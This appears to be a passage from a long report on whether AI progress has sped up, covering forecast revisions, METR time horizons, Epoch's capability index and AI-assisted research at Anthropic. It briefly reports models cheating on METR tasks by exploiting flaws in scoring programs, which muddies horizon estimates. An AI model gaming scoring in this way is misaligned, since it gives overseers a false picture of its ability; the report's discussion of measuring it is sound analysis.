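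Kokotajlo kept the definition of an Automated Coder but changed his estimate of the test result that would correspond to it. He made the revision openly, announcing it, giving a reason and publishing the old date beside the new one. The old forecast could not yet be proved right or wrong, but readers can enter the earlier threshold into the group's online model and see the resulting forecast.

Kokotajlo's reason was weak, though, because how impressive a model seems is a personal judgement. Opus 4.6 was also one of the models whose measured horizons supported the faster trend, so it brought the date forward twice. That would be fair if he had noticed something about Opus 4.6 that the measurements missed, but he did not say in the update what it was. Lifland, who works with the same forecasting model and much the same evidence, puts the required horizon at 125 years, so neither man's threshold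 can be much more than a guess.

By August the group doubted the method too. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead wrote that they did not know which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on programmers' uplift and the other on the revenue of the leading AI company. One of the group had already said in the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that a solid trend in uplift would be better evidence than time horizons. The three methods gave similar dates, which they found encouraging, although they admitted they might have chosen their assumptions to fit what they already believed.

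The August update also changed what the AI Futures Project was forecasting. From then on, the group would assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that it allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, though some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. The group was open about the change, but the new dates can't be compared exactly with the old ones. The change also makes the forecasts less useful for judging acceleration. If an international treaty delayed AGI by five years, the acceleration effect would be minus five years, but a forecast that assumes no such treaty need not change.

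A model can also affect when AGI arrives without affecting the forecast. When a reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra had influenced the August update, one of the forecasters said it had not, because they already expected a series of stronger models every few months. AGI may still arrive sooner than it would have if OpenAI had never built Astra.

### A question with fixed wording

One reader of the April update objected that no company will ever face the choice that defines an Automated Coder, so even Kokotajlo and Lifland might be unable to agree on whether it had arrived. The reply on the AI Futures Project's blog accepted the criticism and asked for a better idea. Metaculus tries to avoid such disputes by writing down in advance what will count. To satisfy its question about the first "weakly general AI", a single system has to:

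- pass a text-based Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
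- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

In August 2025 the median forecast was 2027, and by late July 2026 it was August 2028. The forecasters could not have moved the date by redefining the event, and they had not necessarily become more pessimistic about AI. Almost a year had passed without a system that met the test, and the median had moved back by about a year, so they still expected to wait about two years.

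Fixed wording also allows forecasts to be compared over long periods. In 2020, Lifland's median for this question was 2041. But the test has become hard to run. The Loebner Prize no longer exists, companies rarely publish enough about their training data to show that it contains fewer than ten SAT exams, and no company has much reason to make its best model learn an old video game under these conditions. The median may therefore depend partly on when somebody will bother to run the test and how strictly Metaculus will judge the result. A system that passed would also fall far short of AGI as this report defines it. The site's more demanding question, on the "first general AI system", also requires a robot that can assemble a model car, so a machine could do all cognitive work and still fail.

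### What happened to the claim about the date

Most of these forecasters claimed only that they now expected AGI sooner or later than before, and their evidence was about that. It would be unfair to accuse them of moving the goalposts for not showing that the date itself had changed. The mistake is to repeat "o1 shortened timelines" as a claim that o1 brought AGI closer. A few readers did ask whether DeepSeek had changed the date, and they disagreed about whether it had caused a delay or had little effect. For o1 and o3, people discussed forecasts instead. Finding out whether those models changed the date would require working out when Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek would have trained reasoning models if OpenAI had kept its own secret, and how much of the later progress would have had to wait until they did.

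## Faster benchmark progress since 2024: from a steeper trend to an earlier AGI

When reasoning models arrived, forecasts changed, and from 2024 onwards scores on several broad measures of AI ability also rose faster than before. This faster progress looks like better evidence about the date of AGI than investment or a forecaster's change of mind, because it concerns what AI systems can do. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, took the current pace to suggest a median of three years until AGI, though it expected progress to slow again in 2026 or 2027. Whether that inference holds depends on what the tests measure and how far AGI lies beyond them.

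### How METR measures a time horizon

METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays professionals to do the tasks and records their times. Where it has no reliable time, it uses an estimate.
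3. An AI model attempts each task several times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time a person needs and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if *β* is 1 and a sixteenth if *β* is 0.5.

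A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take 12 hours for a person new to the project, such as a freelancer. An experienced member of staff might need far less time. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a model with this horizon does not work alone for 12 hours. The figure applies only to the kinds of task in the set.

Models occasionally fail tasks that take a person only a few minutes, which flattens the fitted curve and raises its 50% point. In March 2026, METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved the model's record.

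Measurements of the strongest models are very imprecise. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that it failed. He concluded that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

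### How Epoch builds its index

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines nearly 40 benchmarks into a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. No single test can track progress for long, because early models fail nearly all of a hard test and later models pass nearly all of an easy one. Epoch works out the tests' relative difficulty from models that have taken several of them, then places all the models on one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

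A point on Epoch's index has no natural size, unlike a time horizon, which is measured in hours. *General capability*, a forum post about measuring AI progress, compares the index with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. So when the index starts to rise by more points a year, the apparent acceleration depends partly on how Epoch spaced the points.

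### The two accelerations

In its first paper on time horizons, in March 2025, METR found that the horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it published new estimates based on a larger set of tasks, which put the doubling time at 197 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

Part of the change came from the new tasks. On the old ones, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, although the models had not changed. METR said the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, which slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. It published the old and new figures side by side, so readers can see the effect of the revision, but not if they are given only the 89-day figure.

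The new set still had few long tasks. It contained 31 that take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

Then in March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalized steep curves. The correction shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% reduction equals about a month of progress. Excluding the tasks that METR had made public shortened Opus 4.6's horizon more, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspected that the drop just showed how much a handful of tasks can change a model's horizon.

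Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in its own index. It fitted two connected straight lines to the best scores between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the slope rises on 8 April 2024 from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, an increase of almost 90%, though the true increase could be anywhere from 30% to 210%. In a comparable analysis of METR's data, Epoch found a 40% increase starting in October 2024.

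Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models, but its interval for the date of the bend ends in August 2024, a month before OpenAI previewed the first of them. The method may explain this mismatch, because Epoch required the lines before and after the bend to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump in scores, the second line would have to start climbing before the jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped that requirement. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted later scores best. There was a one-off jump between the two lines, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

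That report looked at four measures and found an acceleration in three, all weighted towards mathematics and programming. It found none in the fourth, WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch had only a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. But companies train reasoning models mainly on problems with checkable answers, so it would be unsurprising if other abilities had improved at the old pace.

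### From a doubling time to a date

If time horizons keep growing at a steady rate, the wait for a given horizon is

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

From 12 hours, the horizon of Opus 4.6, to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours takes another 3.6. The waits at METR's three rates are:

| Doubling time | To a month's work | To a year's work |
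|---|---|---|
| 197 days (trend since 2019) | 747 days | 1,450 days |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 497 days | 965 days |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 337 days | 654 days |

The forecast date depends heavily on both the rate of progress and the target. METR's new tasks lowered the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which shortened the wait for a month-long horizon by 77 days. Raising the target to a year of work adds 317 days at the faster rate, about four times as much. Two people who agree about the acceleration can therefore still give very different dates, and someone who quietly changes the target can cancel the acceleration's effect on the date or double it.

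The success rate is another such choice. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR put that model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. The 80% horizon is 3.4 doublings shorter, or about 300 days of progress at the fast rate. A 50% horizon may be the right measure if someone can easily check the work and try again, but it is a poor guide to when a company could leave the work to an AI.

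Scoring rules can matter even more. Models sometimes cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and the measured horizon is lower if those runs count as failures than if they count as successes. In June 2026 METR gave three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol based on different ways of counting cheating: about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. At the fast rate, a model at 11 hours is 348 days away from a month's work, one at 71 hours is 109 days away, and one at 270 hours has already passed it. METR called none of the three figures robust. Commentators can choose among them to argue either that progress has sped up or that it has not.

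Each rule can be defended. A model that cheats on a task has not done it, but a model that can find such a flaw may also be able to do the task without cheating. For a trend, the same rule should apply to every model on the graph. If older models rarely cheated and newer ones often do, changing the rule alters the slope as well as the latest point.

### Was Claude Mythos above the trend?

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview started an argument about whether progress had sped up again. The model was above the earlier trend on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks, which test skills such as breaking into computer systems. Gary Marcus argued that it was close to the trend on Epoch's index.

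Both can be right, because an average over dozens of benchmarks may barely move when one skill improves sharply. Anyone worried about hacking had good reason to look at the cyber tasks, since a normal score on the index doesn't make a jump in cyber skill less dangerous. But such a jump doesn't show that general capability has accelerated.

METR's measurements could not settle the matter. METR put the horizon of Mythos at 16 hours or more, the most its tasks could measure. In the roughly two months between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Mythos, the fast trend would have taken the horizon from 12 hours to 19, and the slow trend would have taken it to 15. It would have been hard to tell these apart even with a precise result. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that METR's confidence intervals are generally narrow enough to show a trend over several years but too wide to show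 one over a few months. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out fifteen months later and was obviously better.

On social media, people still took the result as a sign that AI was taking off. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a newsletter post about that weekend's excitement, noted METR's warning about noise and then asked whether Mythos was another step, or several, towards AGI. By then "faster" had referred to cyber skill, the length of software tasks and general capability, and evidence for one served as evidence for the next. These claims mostly came from different people, so few of them can be accused of moving the goalposts, but a reader who followed the discussion from post to post could easily have substituted one meaning for another.

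Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reported that the combined revenue of leading AI companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But he noted that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and that the total was speeding up because Anthropic was becoming a larger part of it. This can happen even when each company grows at a constant rate. For example, if one company earns $9 billion and triples its revenue every year, and another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold, their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third.

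Better data came in November 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but the public version gives a rate of improvement, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, which is a separate claim and harder to establish.

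Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI) that once METR included Anthropic's unreleased models, the data no longer fitted a description of Mythos as a single step up, with progress at the old pace before and after it. That description had still been possible with only the public models.

How much sooner AGI arrives depends on whether progress took a single step forward or its pace increased for good. A step worth six months of progress brings AGI six months closer, however far off it is. If the pace doubles and stays doubled, the remaining wait halves, from ten years to five, for example. A larger training run could produce a step without a lasting change of pace.

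But METR's finding covers only one company, Anthropic, and Ramez Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of its acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. AGI arrives when the first company builds it, so a company can catch up with the leader without bringing the date forward. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and may therefore exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, part of the acceleration would be a return to normal.

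Later that month, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to its full title, these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

### Benchmark tasks and AGI

If the fast trend is real and continues, a model would be able to do a month's software work with a 50% success rate by about January 2027. A forecast of AGI must also include the time from that milestone to AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, and time horizons provide little evidence about how long that will take. In a January 2026 article, a main author of METR's original paper complained that people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support.

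METR gives several reasons why even a long horizon falls short of automating people's jobs. Most jobs involve other people, goals that nobody has specified exactly and results that a computer cannot score, and METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. It also found that horizons are growing exponentially in other fields, but that their lengths differ greatly, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If the horizon in one field is 1,000 times shorter than in another, reaching the other's current level takes ten doublings, or nearly two and a half years at the fast rate.

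Naam tried to measure the gap for research inside AI companies. From data that OpenAI and Google published, he calculated that their models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. An extrapolation from benchmarks gave a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's. If that ratio stayed the same, it would delay each milestone by five doublings, or about 450 days at the fast rate, but would not change the doubling time. Naam thinks the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. A growing ratio would be a more serious problem for the extrapolation, because the doubling time for real work would be longer too. Five months is a short period, though, and researchers may give a better model harder tasks of the same length.

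An earlier critic had made the point about AGI in *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a combative post from 2025. At the time, METR was extrapolating that models would reach a month-long horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. The critic replied that AGI should be able to do any intellectual task that a human can, including having important new ideas, which takes at least a month and perhaps as long as a doctorate. By that standard, the trend pointed to AGI between about 2030 and 2040. People who expected it sooner also relied on the argument that AI would speed up AI research. The critic thought this argument was partly circular, and that any help from AI coding tools should already show up in the trend.

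In 2026 the critic added a note at the top: "It looks like I was wrong!" The critic didn't specify the mistake. The most obvious candidate is the pace of progress, which the critic had also written seemed to have been slowing for a couple of years and might stall. The formula shows how much the newer data change the forecast if the critic's standard, a doctorate, stays fixed. If a doctorate counts as four working years, or 8,000 hours, it lies 9.4 doublings beyond Opus 4.6. Those doublings would take a little over two years at the fast rate and five at the slow one, so the standard would be met between 2028 and 2031. The objection that a month of programming is not AGI still stands, because no measurement of software tasks could refute it. The critic had at least said beforehand that METR's results would be persuasive if they held up, and admitted the mistake when they did.

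An *AI 2027* author told the critic that METR's first graph had made him slightly more relaxed and had moved his forecast later. The critic had taken the same graph as one of very few reasons to expect AGI sooner. They drew opposite conclusions because they had started from different expectations.

For the same reason, the later acceleration surprised only some people. Mowshowitz wrote that METR's November finding did not surprise him, because he had already made the large changes to his forecast. He mentions that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. An acceleration may still bring AGI closer even if somebody expected it, as with the forecasters who had already allowed for Astra.

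### How much sooner than without reasoning models?

The trend before 2024 is an uncertain baseline because it came from a series of new methods and larger models, and might not have continued without the next one. The critic thought that ordinary language models had stopped improving at long tasks around 2023. A reader disagreed, citing the longer horizons of later models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In METR's original data, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, had one of 30 minutes by October 2024. That is one doubling every eight months. These two noisy measurements are weak evidence that progress would have continued at roughly the old pace.

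At that pace, ordinary models would reach a month-long horizon in about spring 2030, more than three years later than the fast trend predicts. That difference would be the effect of reasoning models only if nobody else had developed them in the meantime, and DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first one within four months. If they would instead have come a year later, the gain is smaller. The field moved about 2.7 times as fast with them, so the formula used for Anthropic gives a gain of 12 × (1 − 1 ÷ 2.7), or about seven and a half months. AGI comes sooner by the same amount if it lies further along the same trend, but it may not come any sooner if it depends on abilities that reasoning models do not improve.

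Hardly anyone in these discussions estimated how far away AGI was. *METR Time Horizons* claimed that it was probably about three years away, based on evidence about the length of software tasks. Early 2029 will be a fair time to score that forecast if people can agree on what counts as AGI. Marcus and others disputed whether Mythos was above trend, which bears on the pace of progress but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the distance to AGI. Most of them used figures from METR, which had announced each change to its tasks and methods and never claimed to know that distance.

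## AI doing AI research: from faster coding to an earlier AGI

METR's view that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration bears on the broader claim that AI is bringing AGI closer by speeding up AI research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Dario Amodei argued in September 2026 that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, wrote in November that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

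Most of the public evidence is about programming, which is easy to count. An argument that starts there has to pass through several quantities before it reaches the date of AGI:

- the share of code that AI writes;
- coding speed, or how many times faster people program with AI;
- research output, or how much more research they get done;
- the pace of AI progress;
- the arrival date.

### From faster coding to fewer months

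Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and AI makes them four times faster at it. Research that used to take eight hours now takes five, one for coding and four for other work, so they get 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 times as much done. But progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which has not changed. If progress grows with research labour to the power 0.4, progress is now 1.6^0.4 ≈ 1.2 times as fast. If AGI was four years away at the old pace, it is now 4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 3.3 years away, or about eight months closer.

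These numbers are invented, but they show how a large gain in coding speed can have a much smaller effect on when AGI arrives. Even if coding took no time, research output would only double, progress would be 1.3 times as fast, and AGI would come about a year sooner. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said it had already run into this problem, because people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

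### Counting code

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research checked the prediction in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Redwood generously took the prediction to be about Anthropic alone and still doubted that it had come true.

The share of Anthropic's code written by AI depends on whose code is counted and what kinds are included. In January 2026, the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny said that AI wrote all of his code, while a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company-wide figure was between 70% and 90%. In June, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Its leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts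 and experimental code.

None of these percentages measures speed. If a programmer writes 1,000 lines of code a week and an AI adds 4,000 lines of unneeded tools, the AI's share is 80%, but the programmer does no more useful work than before.

Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that people use Claude for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic did not gain four years of research from them, since nobody would have spent that long on the job.

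### When developers were slower with AI

The best-known experiment on coding speed is a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025 with open-source developers. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, recalls that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. Among the ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI, the tasks with AI took between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code, so counting lines would have suggested a speedup even though the group had slowed down.

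The AI tools in that trial are far too old to show how much faster people work with the models of 2026. METR found the experiment hard to repeat because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Their reluctance suggests that AI now helps them, but it also means that a new trial would leave out many of the developers AI helps most. When METR surveyed engineers and researchers instead, they reported working about twice as fast with AI.

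METR (2026) tried another method on 5,305 transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and a researcher compared these estimates with the time staff actually spent. For the seven staff members, the estimated times were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the actual times. The comparison covers only tasks that staff chose to give to Claude, so it is weak evidence of how much time they saved over a whole working week.

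Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. Similarly, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that companies where AI now writes nearly all the code ship software moderately faster, but that it remains unclear whether their users are better off. He expects the same pattern in AI research, with people still doing the essential work that is too hard to specify as a task.

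### How much more research?

Kwa tried to work out what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implies for research output. In his simplest model,

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

where 0.5 is his rough figure for the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times as much research.

This is more than the invented example allows, because research there needs code and other work in fixed proportions, so researchers could at most double their code output. If Anthropic's researchers really write eight times as much useful code, they must have found ways to substitute code for some of their other work, such as running more experiments and thinking less about each one. Kwa tried a wide range of assumptions about how easy this substitution is, and the result stayed close to 2.8. If substitution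 is easy, researchers spend most of their time coding and need to be only about five times faster at it to write that much code. If it is hard, they spend less time coding, so they must be more than 20 times faster, which frees a lot of time for everything else.

The doubtful part of the claim is that the code is "useful". If AI code is as wordy as it was in METR's trial, the true increase is about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate for research output falls to roughly double. Researchers might also write code of little value because writing it has become fun. On the other hand, he assumed that AI helps only with code. His own estimate is about 2.5-fold, and he notes that others at METR disagree.

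Anthropic has some evidence about that other work. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the session up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session had ended, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Claude could therefore help researchers catch mistakes, but it was not yet better than them at choosing what to try next.

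### What a fourfold gain would imply

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed a different staff survey, from Anthropic's February risk report, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing.

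Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the answer "four times" means. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, distinguishes several possibilities:

- AI helps as much as if every employee worked four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking;
- AI helps as much as if the company had four times as many employees;
- last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI;
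- AI does some large fraction of the work.

He considers making people faster much more valuable than increasing their number by the same factor. One Redwood Research reader objected that the last two measures ignore how AI changes what a company works on, as Anthropic's 800 fixes illustrate.

Greenblatt then calculated how much AI progress would speed up if everybody really worked four times faster. He assumes that progress in algorithms grows with labour to the power 0.55, so algorithms would improve about 2.15 times as fast. But he attributes only two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so the overall pace would be ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or roughly 1.75 times the old one. He finds exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, which would make the overall pace 1.3 to 2.1 times the old one.

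He did not believe the fourfold figure. In April he guessed that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its employees work about 1.55 times faster, which by his formula makes progress about 1.2 times as fast. That spring, Todd similarly wrote that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

If Greenblatt did come to believe it, he would expect an Automated Coder (AI good enough to replace a company's human programmers) in about 1.3 years instead of four. He explains in a footnote that almost all of this 2.7-year change would come from learning that AI was already further along than he had thought, so it would mostly be a forecast update rather than an acceleration.

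Anthropic converted productivity to progress very differently. In the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, it estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require a productivity uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed, or about 40-fold if the observed uplift was fourfold. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that people would have to work four to nine times faster to double the pace at first, and about ten times faster after some months, because the easiest ideas would run out sooner.

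| Whose estimate | How much faster people must work to double the pace of AI progress |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research | about 5 times |
| The AI Futures Project's model, as Greenblatt understands it | about 8 times |
| Cotra | 4 to 9 times at first, later perhaps 10 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 40 times, if its staff were then 4 times faster |

People could therefore agree that Mythos made Anthropic's researchers four times faster and still disagree about whether AI progress had nearly doubled or hardly changed. Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had an unpublished model of its own, or that its poll measured something vaguer than speed, and he asked the company to say which.

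### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At the level below, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. Claude had reached at least the "collaborates" level in more than 90% of the work and full autonomy in none of it.

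*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Anthropic had reason to check these ratings by hand, because Claude was rating its own contribution.

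Even if the grades are right, the index measures how Anthropic divides its work, not how fast the work goes. Shirin Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But a team that hands over a quarter of its tasks may finish no sooner if it has to wait for computing power or uses the saved time to check the work.

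OpenAI made a similar claim that month about which tasks AI can do. It announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

### Anthropic's test for a doubling

Anthropic's safety policy includes a test for whether AI has dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra summarises it, the company will say this has happened when two conditions hold. First, overall capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, AI must be a plausible cause of the acceleration, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

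In April 2026 Anthropic said it was "well short" of such a doubling. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company's August risk report said AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

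METR is right about this. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader could as easily have taken it to mean 1.3 as 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the test.

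METR published its own assessment the same week, estimating that Anthropic's pace of improvement had doubled. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied its data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They compared the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, and would not have been surprised if the true figure was near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

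The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case some of its apparent acceleration is an error, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI now accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR's reasons for that guess are among the evidence that Anthropic removed, so outsiders cannot check them.

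The staff's own impressions add little evidence. In informal Slack polls in October, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which Cotra notes agrees well with her figure of ten. But Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because respondents had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

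Whether Anthropic has passed its test depends on whether AI alone must double the pace of progress. By METR's central figures, the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase is due to AI. Without AI's help, the models would have been improving 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI made progress 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has probably passed, because the overall pace has doubled and AI is a plausible cause. But Anthropic's phrase "AI-attributable doubling" in April suggests that AI alone must double the pace, and on that reading Anthropic has not passed. The starting rate is also open to dispute, because METR's comparison period includes most of 2025, when AI was already writing some of the code.

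### Whether the speedup feeds itself

In the invented example, AI gives researchers a fixed amount of help. If better AI then helps them more, they build the next model sooner, and it helps them more again. Suppose every month that AI saves leads to a further *r* months of savings in this way. The total is then

total saved = first saving ÷ (1 − *r*)

as long as *r* is less than 1. With a first saving of eight months and *r* = 0.2, the total is ten months. With *r* = 0.5 it is sixteen. If *r* reaches 1, each round saves at least as much as the one before, and the formula no longer gives a finite answer. People who expect an "intelligence explosion" believe that something like this will happen.

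In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam agrees that AI already helps to improve AI but estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to an *r* between 0.1 and 0.2 in the simplified formula. He expects very fast progress without an explosion, but says he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

Cotra thinks a simple extrapolation of METR's results leads to superintelligence within a year. But part of her argument also shows how the speedup could fade. New ideas get harder to find, and the number of human researchers grows at about the same rate as before, so AI's help has to keep increasing to maintain the faster pace. If that help rises and then levels off, progress speeds up for a while and then slows again. In that case, the invented example overstates the time saved.

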